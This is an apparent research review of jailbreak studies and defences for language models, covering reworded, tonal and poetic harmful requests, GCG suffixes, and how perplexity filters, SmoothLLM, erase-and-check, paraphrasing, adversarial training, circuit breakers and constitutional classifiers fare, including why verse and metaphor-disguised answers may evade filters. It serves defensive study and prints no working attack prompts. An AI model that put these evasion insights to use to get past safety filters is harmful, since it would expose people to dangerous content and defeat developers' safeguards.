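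Wording affected individual requests more than it affected these averages. Between 5% and 13% of requests, depending on the model, were safe in their original wording but drew a harmful answer in at least one of the four other wordings. Random variation in the models' answers does not explain this. When the researchers sent the original wording five times to two of the models, with randomness set to the minimum, none of the 370 requests changed from safe to unsafe. An attacker who can try several wordings therefore has an advantage even when no wording works better than the others on average.

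Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, report much larger effects from changes of tone. They rewrote harmful requests in eleven tones, including fearful, curious and polite, and tested 16 models. The largest increase was for a small Llama model, whose success rate on HarmBench requests rose from 7.0% to 64.5%. But averaged over the models, the most effective single tone succeeded on only 13.8% of HarmBench requests, and the least effective on 2.3%. The headline figures apparently count a request as a success if any of the eleven tones worked.

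On that reading, most of the increase comes from having eleven attempts. The average success rate on HarmBench was 10.4% for the original wording and 36.1% for the more natural of the two sets of rewrites. Individually, the eleven tones average 7.4%, which is below the rate for the original wording. Eleven independent attempts at 7.4% would succeed at least once 57% of the time, so the rewrites could reach 36.1% without any tone being especially effective. Fearful, curious and compassionate requests succeeded somewhat more often than the originals, and hostile ones less often.

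The largest effects come from Icaro Lab's other attacks, which change more than the style. Galisai and colleagues' five styles raised the average success rate from 3.84% to between 36.8% and 64.7%, but each also gave the model an analytical task that hid the goal. The lab's *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* reports a 71.3% success rate across 26 models for prompts that ask for an analysis of a story. Its researchers attribute this to the combination of style, fiction and the analytical task. They had predicted that asking for an analysis would work better than making the same requests in direct or fictional prose, but they report no results for either comparison.

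It is also unclear whether the 71.3% covers all 40 tales the team wrote or only the ten most successful. The caption to the results for individual models refers to all 40, but three other captions give the same overall figure for only those ten. The individual rates fit neither description if each model received each tale once. Qwen3-Max's rate is 94%, but the nearest possible rates are 92.5% and 95% with 40 tales, and 90% and 100% with ten. Repeated attempts or missing answers could explain this. If the figure covers only the ten best tales, it overstates how well a typical one works.

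| Study | Change to the request | Original | Rewritten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhou and colleagues | Four rewordings, counted separately | 5.4% to 18.9%, by model | 4.3% to 20.0% |
| Panda and Rai, HarmBench | Eleven tones, counted separately | 10.4% | 2.3% to 13.8% |
| Galisai and colleagues | Five styles, each with a task | 3.84% | 36.8% to 64.7% |
| *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* | Story analysis | not reported | 71.3% |

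The studies used different models, requests and judges, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, changes of wording or tone individually had small effects, while the large effects came from rewritings that also hid the goal. The machine-written poems (43%) belong in the second group if their instruction resembled the printed one. The simplest reading is that concealment explains much of the poetry result. But no study has compared concealed requests in verse with concealed requests in prose, so verse may also have a separate effect.

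### The refusal direction has not been tested on poems

No published study appears to have measured whether poems move a model's activations away from the refusal direction, as adversarial suffixes do. Icaro Lab proposes a similar idea in a passage that Queiroz quotes. It compares safety training to alarms placed in certain regions of a map, and suggests that a poem takes the model along a path that avoids them. Sorokoletova and colleagues propose, as future work, looking for a direction in the activations that corresponds to a "poetic processing mode" and weakening it to see whether poems stop working as jailbreaks.

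The measurement would be informative because poems and suffixes could suppress refusal differently. A suffix cannot erase the signs of harm at the request's own words, but a poem replaces those words, so the signs might never appear. Some researchers have found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, which would allow a test. If a successful poem had low values on both, the model probably did not represent the request as harmful. If harmfulness stayed high while refusal fell, the model represented the harm and answered anyway, which would make poems more like suffixes. The result might depend on the directions chosen, because *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) describes the number of directions that control refusal as still unsettled.

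The closest existing test concerns tone of voice. *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026) measured the refusal direction in Qwen2-Audio, a model that accepts speech. Neutral speech scored +0.42 along the direction, fast speech −0.18 and panicked speech −0.31, so the refusal signal was weaker for fast and panicked speech. The researchers call the analysis exploratory and say it cannot distinguish between several explanations, including that the recordings were unlike the model's training data.

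## Defences that look for odd text, and why a poem passes them

GCG suffixes look nothing like ordinary writing. Between August and October 2023, soon after Zou and colleagues published the method, four research teams proposed defences that exploit this. They argued that, unlike most prompts, a suffix has improbable tokens, stops working after small changes, and leaves a plain harmful request when deleted. A defender can check for these properties without retraining the model.

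These checks seem likely to miss a poem, because it is readable and its request is spread through the whole text. No published study appears to have tested them on harmful verse, so this prediction rests on how the defences work and on results for other readable jailbreaks.

### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, calculated it with GPT-2 using the standard formula

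$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where $x$ is a text of $t$ tokens and $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability of each token given the ones before it. The negative logarithm of a probability is measured in nats. A token with a probability of 5% contributes about 3 nats, and one with a probability of 0.012% contributes about 9. The formula averages these contributions and takes the exponential.

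Suppose a harmful request averages 3 nats per token, which gives a perplexity of $e^3$, or about 20. An attacker adds a suffix of the same length that averages 9 nats. The whole prompt then averages 6 nats, a perplexity of about 403. A poem that averages 4 nats has a perplexity of about 55. A filter that blocks everything above 200 would stop the prompt with the suffix and let the poem through.

Alon and Kamfonas used GCG to make about 1,400 prompts with suffixes. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, and all those that they counted as real attacks were above 200. But when they scored about 175,000 ordinary prompts, some had perplexities ten times as high as the attacks. Short phrases, computer code, mathematics, misspellings and text in languages other than English could all score highly, and unusual names presumably would too. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language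 Models* (2024), GPT-2 assigns "This film is good" a perplexity of 137, and doubling the last letter raises it to 1,045. The best single threshold in Alon and Kamfonas's tests was about 1,000, so a filter using it would flag the sentence for this typo alone.

To reduce false alarms, they trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. Prompts with suffixes are fairly long, whereas many ordinary prompts with very high perplexity were short. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 real suffix attacks in the test set, but it missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks, which had perplexities similar to those of ordinary text.

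*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested perplexity filters on five open models. The threshold was the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request, so that only text added by the attack could trigger the filter. On each model, at most 1% of the suffix attacks got past it.

Averaging works less well on long requests because they dilute the suffix. If the request in the example were four times as long as the suffix, the average would be 4.2 nats and the perplexity only about 67, close to the poem's. Jain and colleagues therefore also scored the prompt in windows of ten tokens and blocked it if any window was too improbable, which stopped every attack.

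On average, the whole-prompt filter also flagged 6% of a set of ordinary, harmless instructions and the windowed filter 9%, with a high of 16% on one model. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a filter with a 9% false-alarm rate flags about 90 harmless prompts for every attack it catches. Jain and colleagues considered refusing so many prompts untenable, but suggested that a service could pass flagged prompts to a second defence. A service used by many programmers or speakers of less common languages would probably see more false alarms.

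Each scoring model also needs its own threshold, because perplexities from different models are not comparable (*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, 2024).

Strings from an ordinary GCG-style search still stand out. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), perplexity almost perfectly separated 128 such strings from real chatbot queries, although the strings were made to identify a model, not to jailbreak it. But adaptive attacks have weakened several of the defences of 2023. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) note in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* that fluent suffixes can match the perplexity of ordinary prompts. They propose tracking the model's uncertainty from token to token and flagging a prompt when it keeps drifting upwards, while ignoring isolated spikes.

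Lowering the threshold is not a practical way to catch poems. A filter strict enough to stop the invented poem, at 55, would also block "This film is good", at 137, and harmless poems, which can be as improbable as harmful ones. The figure of 4 nats is only an illustration, and nobody appears to have published the perplexities of adversarial poems. Those with archaic words or tangled syntax could score much higher.

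### Random changes and a vote

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that suffixes are fragile. GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama 2. When the team randomly changed 10% of the characters in each suffix, the success rate fell below 1% for some kinds of change.

The SmoothLLM defence makes several copies of the prompt and randomly changes some characters in each. It changes characters throughout the prompt because it has no information about where a suffix might be. The model answers every copy, and a judge decides whether each answer is harmful. SmoothLLM then returns one of the harmful answers if more than half are harmful, and one of the safe answers otherwise.

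With ten copies, an attack therefore needs at least six harmful answers. If each copy succeeds independently with probability $p$, the attack's chance of success is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{10-k}$$

A fragile suffix with a 20% chance of success per altered copy has a 0.6% chance of succeeding after the vote, while a prompt with a 90% chance per copy has a 99.8% chance. Voting makes an attack less likely to succeed when its chance per copy is below the break-even point of just under 60%, and more likely when it is above.

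SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate to below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2 when it used more than six copies of the prompt and replaced characters at random. Even two copies reduced the rate from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2. But the model has to answer every copy, even when the prompt is harmless, and the random changes make its answers worse. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

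The paper also gives a mathematical guarantee. It assumes that an attack always works until a certain number of the suffix's characters have changed, and always fails after that. Robey and colleagues call this assumption a simplification. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) has since proposed a probabilistic certificate for the same defence.

Readable text seems more likely to behave like the prompt with the 90% chance. People can understand a sentence with a few wrong letters, and language models usually can too. If a poem works because the model understands its metaphors, changing some characters should often leave the attack intact, though this is an inference rather than a test result.

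Results for PAIR, in which a second language model writes and revises readable jailbreaks, suggest that the inference may be too simple. SmoothLLM halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4 and reduced it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5, although it was less effective against these prompts than against suffixes on two of the three models. Poems might also be easier to disrupt than prose if their meaning depends on a few unusual words.

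Jain and colleagues tried a milder way of disrupting suffixes, which left the text unchanged but split some of its tokens into smaller ones. The attack's success rate on Vicuna fell from 79% to 52%, but the rate for harmful requests without a suffix rose from 6% to 11%. The model apparently refused these requests less reliably when their tokens were divided in an unfamiliar way.

### Erase-and-check

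Other defences rely on the suffix being removable. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposes *erase-and-check*, which runs a safety filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to a limit of $d$ tokens. If the filter labels any version harmful, the procedure rejects the prompt.

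Suppose a 12-token request has a 20-token suffix and $d$ is 20. The filter examines 21 versions, and the last is the original request with no suffix. If the filter recognises that request as harmful, the attack fails, whatever the suffix contains. The guarantee is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{erase-and-check}(P + \alpha)\right] \geq \mathbb{E}\left[\text{filter}(P)\right] \quad \text{for every suffix } \alpha \text{ of at most } d \text{ tokens}$$

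where $P$ is a harmful request and each expectation is the share of such requests labelled harmful. In other words, the procedure catches at least as many attacked requests as the filter catches plain ones. This holds for suffixes that nobody has invented yet, including those designed with full knowledge of the defence, as long as they are within the length limit.

The guarantee holds only for requests that the filter can recognise as harmful. Kumar and colleagues tried two filters. Llama 2 flagged 92% of AdvBench's 520 requests as harmful, and a small classifier flagged all of 120 test requests. They had trained the classifier on other requests from AdvBench, which has many near-duplicates, so it would probably do worse on requests from elsewhere.

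Every extra check also adds a chance of a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless texts, and its errors are independent, 21 checks produce a false alarm for 10% of harmless prompts. Erasing words can also make a harmless prompt look dangerous, as when "How do I kill a frozen program?" loses its end and becomes "How do I kill". Kumar and colleagues trained their classifier on shortened harmless prompts to prevent such mistakes. In their tests, 97% of harmless prompts were accepted with Llama 2 as the filter and 98% with the classifier. However, ChatGPT wrote those prompts, and real ones may be harder to classify.

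The number of checks depends on where the attacker may put the extra tokens. For a suffix, it grows linearly with $d$. If the tokens could be anywhere in the prompt, the procedure would have to try erasing every possible combination. A 30-token prompt has about 768,000 versions with up to six tokens missing. Even with the small classifier, checking for scattered insertions of up to six tokens took 28 seconds per prompt. A faster variant checks a random 30% of the versions with tokens removed from the end. It caught more than 90% of GCG attacks on the classifier but has no guarantee.

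The guarantee does not cover poems, because it requires the original request to appear once the right tokens are erased, and erasing words from a poem does not leave the prose request. The filter might still recognise the whole poem as harmful, but an ordinary check of the prompt would do the same without erasing any tokens.

### Paraphrasing

Jain and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each prompt before the target model received it. A paraphrase should keep the request but not the exact string of meaningless tokens.

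| Target | Plain request | With suffix | With suffix, paraphrased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-7B | 5% | 79% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31% | 96% | 33% |
| Alpaca-7B | 95% | 96% | 88% |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It did little for Alpaca, which complied with almost every request even without a suffix, because paraphrasing cannot make a model refuse requests it never learned to refuse. The attack's success rate fell slightly on Alpaca because GPT-3.5 refused to paraphrase some requests.

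Paraphrasing ordinary prompts lowered scores on a benchmark of general instructions by about 10% to 15%. Sometimes GPT-3.5 answered the prompt instead of rewording it, so the target model received an answer instead of a question. Jain and colleagues therefore recommended paraphrasing only prompts that a detector had already flagged. A perplexity filter would be a natural detector for suffixes, but if it misses a poem, the poem won't be paraphrased.

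*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) keeps SmoothLLM's vote but replaces the random character changes with rewrites that keep the meaning, such as summaries and paraphrases, to avoid much of SmoothLLM's loss of quality. This makes sense for suffixes, but if a readable jailbreak works through its meaning, a faithful rewrite may preserve the attack.

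### Tests on other readable jailbreaks

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) comes closest to testing the defences on poems. It tried them on 100 single-turn jailbreaks, such as role play and invented scenarios, using six open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters. Four of the models refused every prompt even without a defence, so most of the results depend on the other two, Phi-4 and Granite 4.1.

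| Defence | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Mean of six models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24% | 56% | 13.3% |
| Perplexity filter | 11% | 52% | 11.5% |
| SmoothLLM | 38% | 49% | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-check | 20% | 43% | 13.2% |
| Semantic smoothing | 32% | 62.5% | 16.0% |

No defence gave consistent protection. Pratap and colleagues also conclude that defences sometimes make a model less safe, because attacks on Phi-4 had a success rate 14 points higher with SmoothLLM than with no defence. That conclusion is doubtful. Their perplexity filter detected nothing in 3,000 records, so it cannot have blocked any attacks, yet the success rate on Phi-4 was 13 points lower with the filter than with no defence. Something else, perhaps random variation or a difference in procedure, must have caused that drop, and it could also have caused the increase with SmoothLLM.

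The filters' individual verdicts are better evidence. For erase-and-check, the team erased up to 10%, 30% and 50% of each prompt. The success rate was the same at all three limits, and the safety filter gave every shortened version of a prompt the same verdict. Erasing text therefore never exposed a harmful request that the filter had missed in the full prompt.

The perplexity result is less informative than it looks, because Pratap and colleagues defined the jailbreaks they were studying as fluent text with ordinary perplexity, which a perplexity filter could hardly have caught. Robey and colleagues found that a perplexity filter reduced PAIR's success rate by 32% across four models, so some readable jailbreaks have high enough perplexity to be blocked. Whether poems fit Pratap and colleagues' definition is unknown.

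### Turning verse into prose

A paraphraser might work better against poems if it rewrote them as plain prose, because safety training mostly covered that kind of wording. No published study appears to have tested this on harmful poems.

Panda and Rai tested the same idea on their eleven tones of voice by having GPT-4.1 rewrite each request in a neutral style before it reached the target model. Averaged over the 16 models, the success rate on HarmBench requests fell from 36.1% to 11.0%, close to the 10.4% for the original wording. As with Jain and colleagues' suffixes, rewriting seemed to remove the effect of the attack and leave the model's ordinary failure rate. But the 36.1% seems to be based on eleven attempts per request, one for each tone. If the 11.0% is based on fewer, part of the fall comes from the smaller number of attempts.

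Panda and Rai argue that the drop is causal evidence that style drives the attacks, but their results on another set of requests, JailbreakHub, complicate this. The average success rate there was 32.1% for the original wording, 48.7% for the rewrites in different tones and only 5.7% after neutralisation. If neutralisation had removed only the added tone, the rate should have returned to about 32%. Either the original requests already had some persuasive framing, or GPT-4.1 changed their content as well as their style. Rewriting requests to make them less harmful may be a good defence, but a lower success rate afterwards is weak evidence that style made the attacks succeed.

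To turn a poem into a plain request, the rewriter would have to remove rhyme and line breaks and also say what the metaphors stand for, since Sorokoletova and colleagues found that restoring explicit vocabulary affected whether poems worked. They conclude that defences must do more than spot individual poetic devices or harmful keywords. If the rewriter kept the metaphors, it would produce a disguised request in prose, and nobody knows how often those succeed.

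The average rates for prose and verse that Bisconti and colleagues reported give a rough idea of the possible benefit. Suppose a rewriter recovers the plain request from 80% of the poems and leaves the other 20% as effective as before. The expected rate of unsafe answers is then

$$0.8 \times 8.08\% + 0.2 \times 43.07\% \approx 15.1\%$$

The true figure could be lower, because a poem that the rewriter cannot interpret may also be too obscure for the target model to answer. It could be higher if the target model can interpret metaphors that the rewriter cannot, which is a reason not to use a rewriter much weaker than the target.

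Normalisation would also affect harmless uses of poetry. Someone who asks for comments on their poem's metre would get comments on a prose summary. A service could avoid this by sending the prose version only to a safety filter and the original to the chatbot, but the filter would then have to recognise the harm.

A useful test would run the machine-written poems through a rewriter and measure how often the target model still gave harmful answers. Doing the same with harmless poems would show how many good answers the defence spoiled, and rewriting the original prose requests would show whether the rewriter also softened their content.

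## Defences that act on intent or on the answer

Defences that respond to what a request asks for, or to what the answer contains, should in principle work on a poem as well as on a suffix. Developers build some of these defences into the model through further training and run others as separate programs that can stop an answer. Perplexity filters and random character changes, by contrast, respond to how a request is written.

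No published study appears to have compared one model's answers to harmful requests in verse before and after adding any of these defences. The nearest evidence comes from models in the 25-model poetry test whose training methods are known.

### Training a model on attacks

Adversarial training adds attacks to a model's safety training. Mazeika and colleagues included one such method, R2D2, in their 2024 HarmBench paper. During training, a GCG search keeps updating a pool of suffixes designed to attack the model, and the model learns to refuse requests that contain them. The pool has to keep changing because the model soon learns to resist any fixed set.

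GCG succeeded on about 6% of requests to a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way, compared with about 30% for Llama 2 models. But PAIR, which writes readable jailbreaks, still succeeded about half the time. Ehghaghi and colleagues later saw the reverse in Qwen3-4B, where extra safety training helped against a readable attack but raised GCG's success rate. Both results suggest that a model mainly learns to resist attacks like the ones in its training. If so, training on suffixes would do little against poems.

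*Latent adversarial training* avoids choosing particular strings. It changes the model's activations directly and trains the model to behave well despite the change:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta, x, \delta)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for a request, and $\delta$ for a change to the activations no larger than $\epsilon$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is high when the desired answer, such as a refusal, is improbable. The inner step finds the change that raises the loss most, and the outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss under that change. Activations can vary smoothly, so using the gradient to find a damaging change is much faster than using GCG to find a string. In 2024 tests, models trained this way resisted jailbreaks better than models trained with R2D2, and training them took far less computation.

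A poem also changes a model's activations, so this training could in principle defend against poetic jailbreaks without including any poems. That would work only if the poem's effect resembles changes within the limit $\epsilon$, and nobody appears to have measured whether it does.

### Disrupting a harmful answer

*Circuit breakers*, which Andy Zou and others proposed in 2024, act on the activations that accompany harmful content. The training compares the model's activations with those of a frozen copy of the original. For harmful text it penalises similarity, and for harmless text it penalises difference:

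$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} = \max\left(0,\ \cos(\mathbf{a}_{\text{old}}, \mathbf{a}_{\text{new}})\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}} = \left\|\mathbf{a}_{\text{old}} - \mathbf{a}_{\text{new}}\right\|$$

Suppose the original activation on a harmful sentence is (2, 0). If the new activation is (1, 1), the cosine is about 0.71 and the penalty is still large. If the new activation is (0, 3), the two are perpendicular and the penalty is zero. The model can then no longer use its original representation of that content, and an answer that starts out harmful tends to break off or turn into nonsense.

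On Llama-3-8B, this training cut GCG's success rate from about 45% to under 3% and barely changed scores on general benchmarks. Because the training targets harmful content, the wording of the request should matter less. A poem that gets the model to give plain instructions should trigger the same disruption as a prose request, but an answer that stays in metaphor might not.

Qi, Panda and colleagues trained models on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which has a similar advantage. A model that fails to recognise a harmful request in a poem has another chance to refuse once its own answer makes the subject plain. They tested the method against suffixes and against attacks that supply the opening of the answer, but not against verse.

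Most of the attacks behind these figures were not designed around the defence being tested. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in 2025 that adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a specific defence, defeated many published defences.

### Reasoning over a written policy

A model can also reason about a request before answering it. In *deliberative alignment*, which OpenAI described in December 2024, a model first writes sample reasoning with a safety policy in its prompt. Developers then train the model to produce the same reasoning without the policy in the prompt, so that it learns the policy's content. Finally, they apply reinforcement learning, in which a judge model that is given the policy scores the answers.

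OpenAI reported that o1, a model trained this way, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests. Training on ordinary English examples carried over to encoded requests and other languages, and a defence against verse would need to generalise in the same way. The extra reasoning takes computing time, and the model can still reach the wrong conclusion.

OpenAI also used deliberative alignment to train its gpt-oss models, so results for those models give some idea of how well the method works against each attack. GCG rarely worked on gpt-oss-20b in Tan and colleagues' tests, but in the poetry study that model gave unsafe answers to 65% of the hand-written poems, and the larger gpt-oss-120b did so for half. The studies used different requests and judges, and neither model has a version without the training to compare against. The method may therefore have helped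 a good deal, but it clearly did not make the models reliable against carefully written verse.

The GPT-5 models, which also reason before answering, did much better in the poetry study. But OpenAI had by then changed what it rewarded in their training, which could explain the improvement just as well.

### Safety examples in varied styles

If models fail on verse because their safety training contained mostly prose, the obvious remedy is to add verse to it. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this in *When Style Breaks Safety*, but their "poem" prompts state the harmful subject in ordinary words and ask only for the answer to be a poem.

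The study split 2,134 harmful requests from seven benchmarks into a style pattern, such as an instruction to make a list, and the harmful subject. Of 36 models, 32 gave harmful answers more often to the full request than to the subject alone. This difference may not be due to style alone, because a bare noun phrase isn't a request and a model may have nothing to comply with. However, the effect also appeared in a separate experiment with artificial style patterns.

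In experiments, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on harmless instructions that all asked for lists, or all asked for poems, made it much easier to jailbreak, especially with harmful requests in the same style. The model had apparently learned to associate that style with requests it should answer. Mixing in instructions without the style reduced the effect.

The SafeStyle defence adds 50 safety examples to 10,000 training instructions, matching their style. The table shows the percentage-point change in attack success rate when developers fine-tune a model on poem-writing instructions and then test it with harmful requests for poems.

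| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No safety measures | +29.1 | +39.4 | +28.2 |
| Safety examples in ordinary styles | +8.0 | +16.6 | +19.4 |
| Limits on changes to the first answer tokens | +0.1 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| SafeStyle | −5.2 | −1.5 | −0.6 |

Ordinary safety examples helped, but examples in the same style helped much more. The method in the third row, from Qi and colleagues' work on shallow alignment, stops fine-tuning from changing how answers begin. It protected the models almost as well as SafeStyle on this test, but they improved less at writing poems. SafeStyle had its largest effect on harmful requests for answers in Shakespearean English, reducing their success rate by 50.5 points on Qwen and 34.0 on Llama.

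Xiao and colleagues also report that the protection held for styles absent from the training. If so, a developer would not need examples of every style an attacker might choose. But SafeStyle mainly preserves a model's existing refusals while it is fine-tuned for another purpose, and none of the tests hides the request in imagery. The results support trying safety training that includes harmful requests written as verse, with harmless verse added so that the model does not simply learn to refuse poems.

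### Classifiers around the model

A service can add a *classifier*, a program that labels text as allowed or forbidden, without changing the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Anthropic with one classifier for requests and another for answers. The system covers a narrow area, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

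The written rules list kinds of content that are permitted, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and kinds that are forbidden, such as help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training generates requests and answers of both kinds. The team then varies them through translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak techniques, and trains the classifiers on the results. When a new danger appears, the team can change the list and generate new examples. The permitted categories matter as much as the forbidden ones because they teach the classifiers what not to block.

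The answer classifier works while the model is still writing. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful:

$$p(y = 1 \mid t_{1:k})$$

where $t_{1:k}$ is the answer so far and $y = 1$ means that the whole answer is harmful. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the estimates rise from 0.05 to 0.35 and then to 0.90. The system stops the answer at 0.90, and the user keeps only what has already appeared. Because this classifier never reads the request, a suffix that changes only the request cannot confuse it directly. Sharma and colleagues list GCG among the attacks that it mitigates.

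They tested an early version by inviting 405 people to break it, with rewards of up to $15,000. The goal was to find a universal jailbreak, which here means a single strategy that draws detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a dangerous field. The researchers argue that a non-expert would need this, since weapons development involves many steps and a non-expert cannot check the answers. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody got the system to answer all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

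That version refused far too many harmless requests to be practical. A later one, trained to block information on chemical weapons, refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate on Anthropic's ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computation. The thousands of hours of human testing were done on the earlier version, so they do not show how robust the later one was.

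One apparent success against the early version came from a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had triggered. The defence therefore depends on the software that responds to the classifier's output as well as on the classifier's accuracy.

### Reading the request and the answer together

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two weaknesses in separate request and answer classifiers. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless material so the request classifier missed it. They could also get the model to disguise its answer with metaphors, riddles or innocent words in place of chemical names. Such an answer can look harmless to a classifier that has not seen the request.

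Their replacement, the *exchange classifier*, reads each part of the answer together with the request. It caught more of these attacks but needed 50% more computation. To reduce this, the team added a first check that examines every exchange using little computation and passes only suspicious ones to the full classifier. In the final system, the first check is a linear probe, which calculates a score from the activations the model produces while writing. The researchers estimate that a probe for a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or some 20,000 times as many.

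The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier. For those exchanges the system combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

A positive score means harm is more likely than not. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the classifier's score outweighs the probe's. Combining them works well because they tend to make different mistakes.

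The team again paid people to attack each system. They recorded a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single attack drew detailed harmful answers to more than five of eight questions.

| System | Vulnerabilities | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
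| Exchange classifiers in two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The newest system clearly needs less computation than the separate classifiers. If they added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, as in 2025, the newest system would add less than 1%. Refusals fell by less than the paper's introduction suggests. The introduction compares the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%, but the researchers' own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%.

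The gain in robustness is less certain. Even if the exchange classifier were no better than the separate ones, its share of the attempts means it would have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities by chance about a quarter of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and a result that good would happen by chance less than 5% of the time. The comparison is rough because the systems guarded different models and the questions and rewards changed between rounds.

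Nobody in the paid programme found an attack that got either two-stage system to answer all eight questions in detail. Experts outside the programme found such attacks on the version without the probe, but they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort.

### When a plain answer gives a poem away

A disguised request can be hard to recognise, but the attacker usually wants an answer that is easy to use. Queiroz relays the original poetry study's argument that safety filters are tuned to technical and conversational prose. A filter may therefore miss a harmful request written as a poem but catch the model's answer, because the answer is in plain prose.

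Suppose a user asks the library chatbot, in verse, whose hand put out the candle in the house on the hill. A filter on requests might let the question through as a poem about a house. If the chatbot replies that the butler killed the colonel, a filter on answers can catch the spoiler without interpreting the poem. But if the chatbot replies in the same metaphor, that the hand that polishes the silver put out the candle, the answer filter also needs the question to detect the spoiler.

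| | Plain answer | Disguised answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request | Either check can work | A check on the request can work |
| Disguised request | A check on the answer can work | The classifier has to interpret both together |

Answers to poems are sometimes disguised. One of the two unsafe answers that Bisconti and colleagues printed kept the imagery of its poem. Nobody has published the share of successful poems that get plain answers, which is needed to estimate how much an answer check would help.

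Disguise also makes an attack less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the answer. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and to 49% under the other. Neither attack produced answers that can be decoded only with the request, so the figures may not apply to metaphors. But a non-expert who receives a metaphorical answer has to translate it back into materials and steps and cannot easily tell whether the translation is right. The gap between the two attacks is still concerning, because a better disguise might reduce accuracy much less.

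A probe might detect a harmful request in a poem even if the answer stays in metaphor. To answer usefully, the model has to identify the request, and its activations may contain some trace of it. Whether they do is the same open question as whether a model represents a successful jailbreak poem as harmful.

Even a plainly worded answer can get past a classifier, because the classifier may not cover its subject. Anthropic's research systems concentrate on weapons, while the poetry study also covered subjects such as privacy and defamation. Bisconti and colleagues argued in advance that success across all subjects would point to a weakness in general safety mechanisms rather than in filters for particular subjects. They did not test separate filters, so their results do not show how well a weapons classifier would do on the poems about weapons. An answer can also be ambiguous, when the same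 information would help a security engineer and an intruder. The harm then depends on who is asking, which cannot be determined from the answer alone.

Researchers could test this without writing new poems. They could run each answer already collected in the poetry study through a classifier twice, once alongside its poem and once alone, and do the same with answers to harmless poems to measure false alarms.

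### Why false alarms dominate

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier mostly flags harmless ones. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful, and a classifier detects 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It catches 95 harmful requests and raises 0.005 × 999,900, or about 5,000, false alarms. The share of flagged requests that are really harmful is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 5{,}000} \approx 1.9\%$$

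Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would leave about 500 false alarms and raise the share of flagged requests that are harmful to 16%. Improving detection from 95% to 100% would catch only five more harmful requests. For most users, the false-alarm rate therefore matters far more than the detection rate, although missing a single request about a weapon could matter more than thousands of unnecessary refusals.

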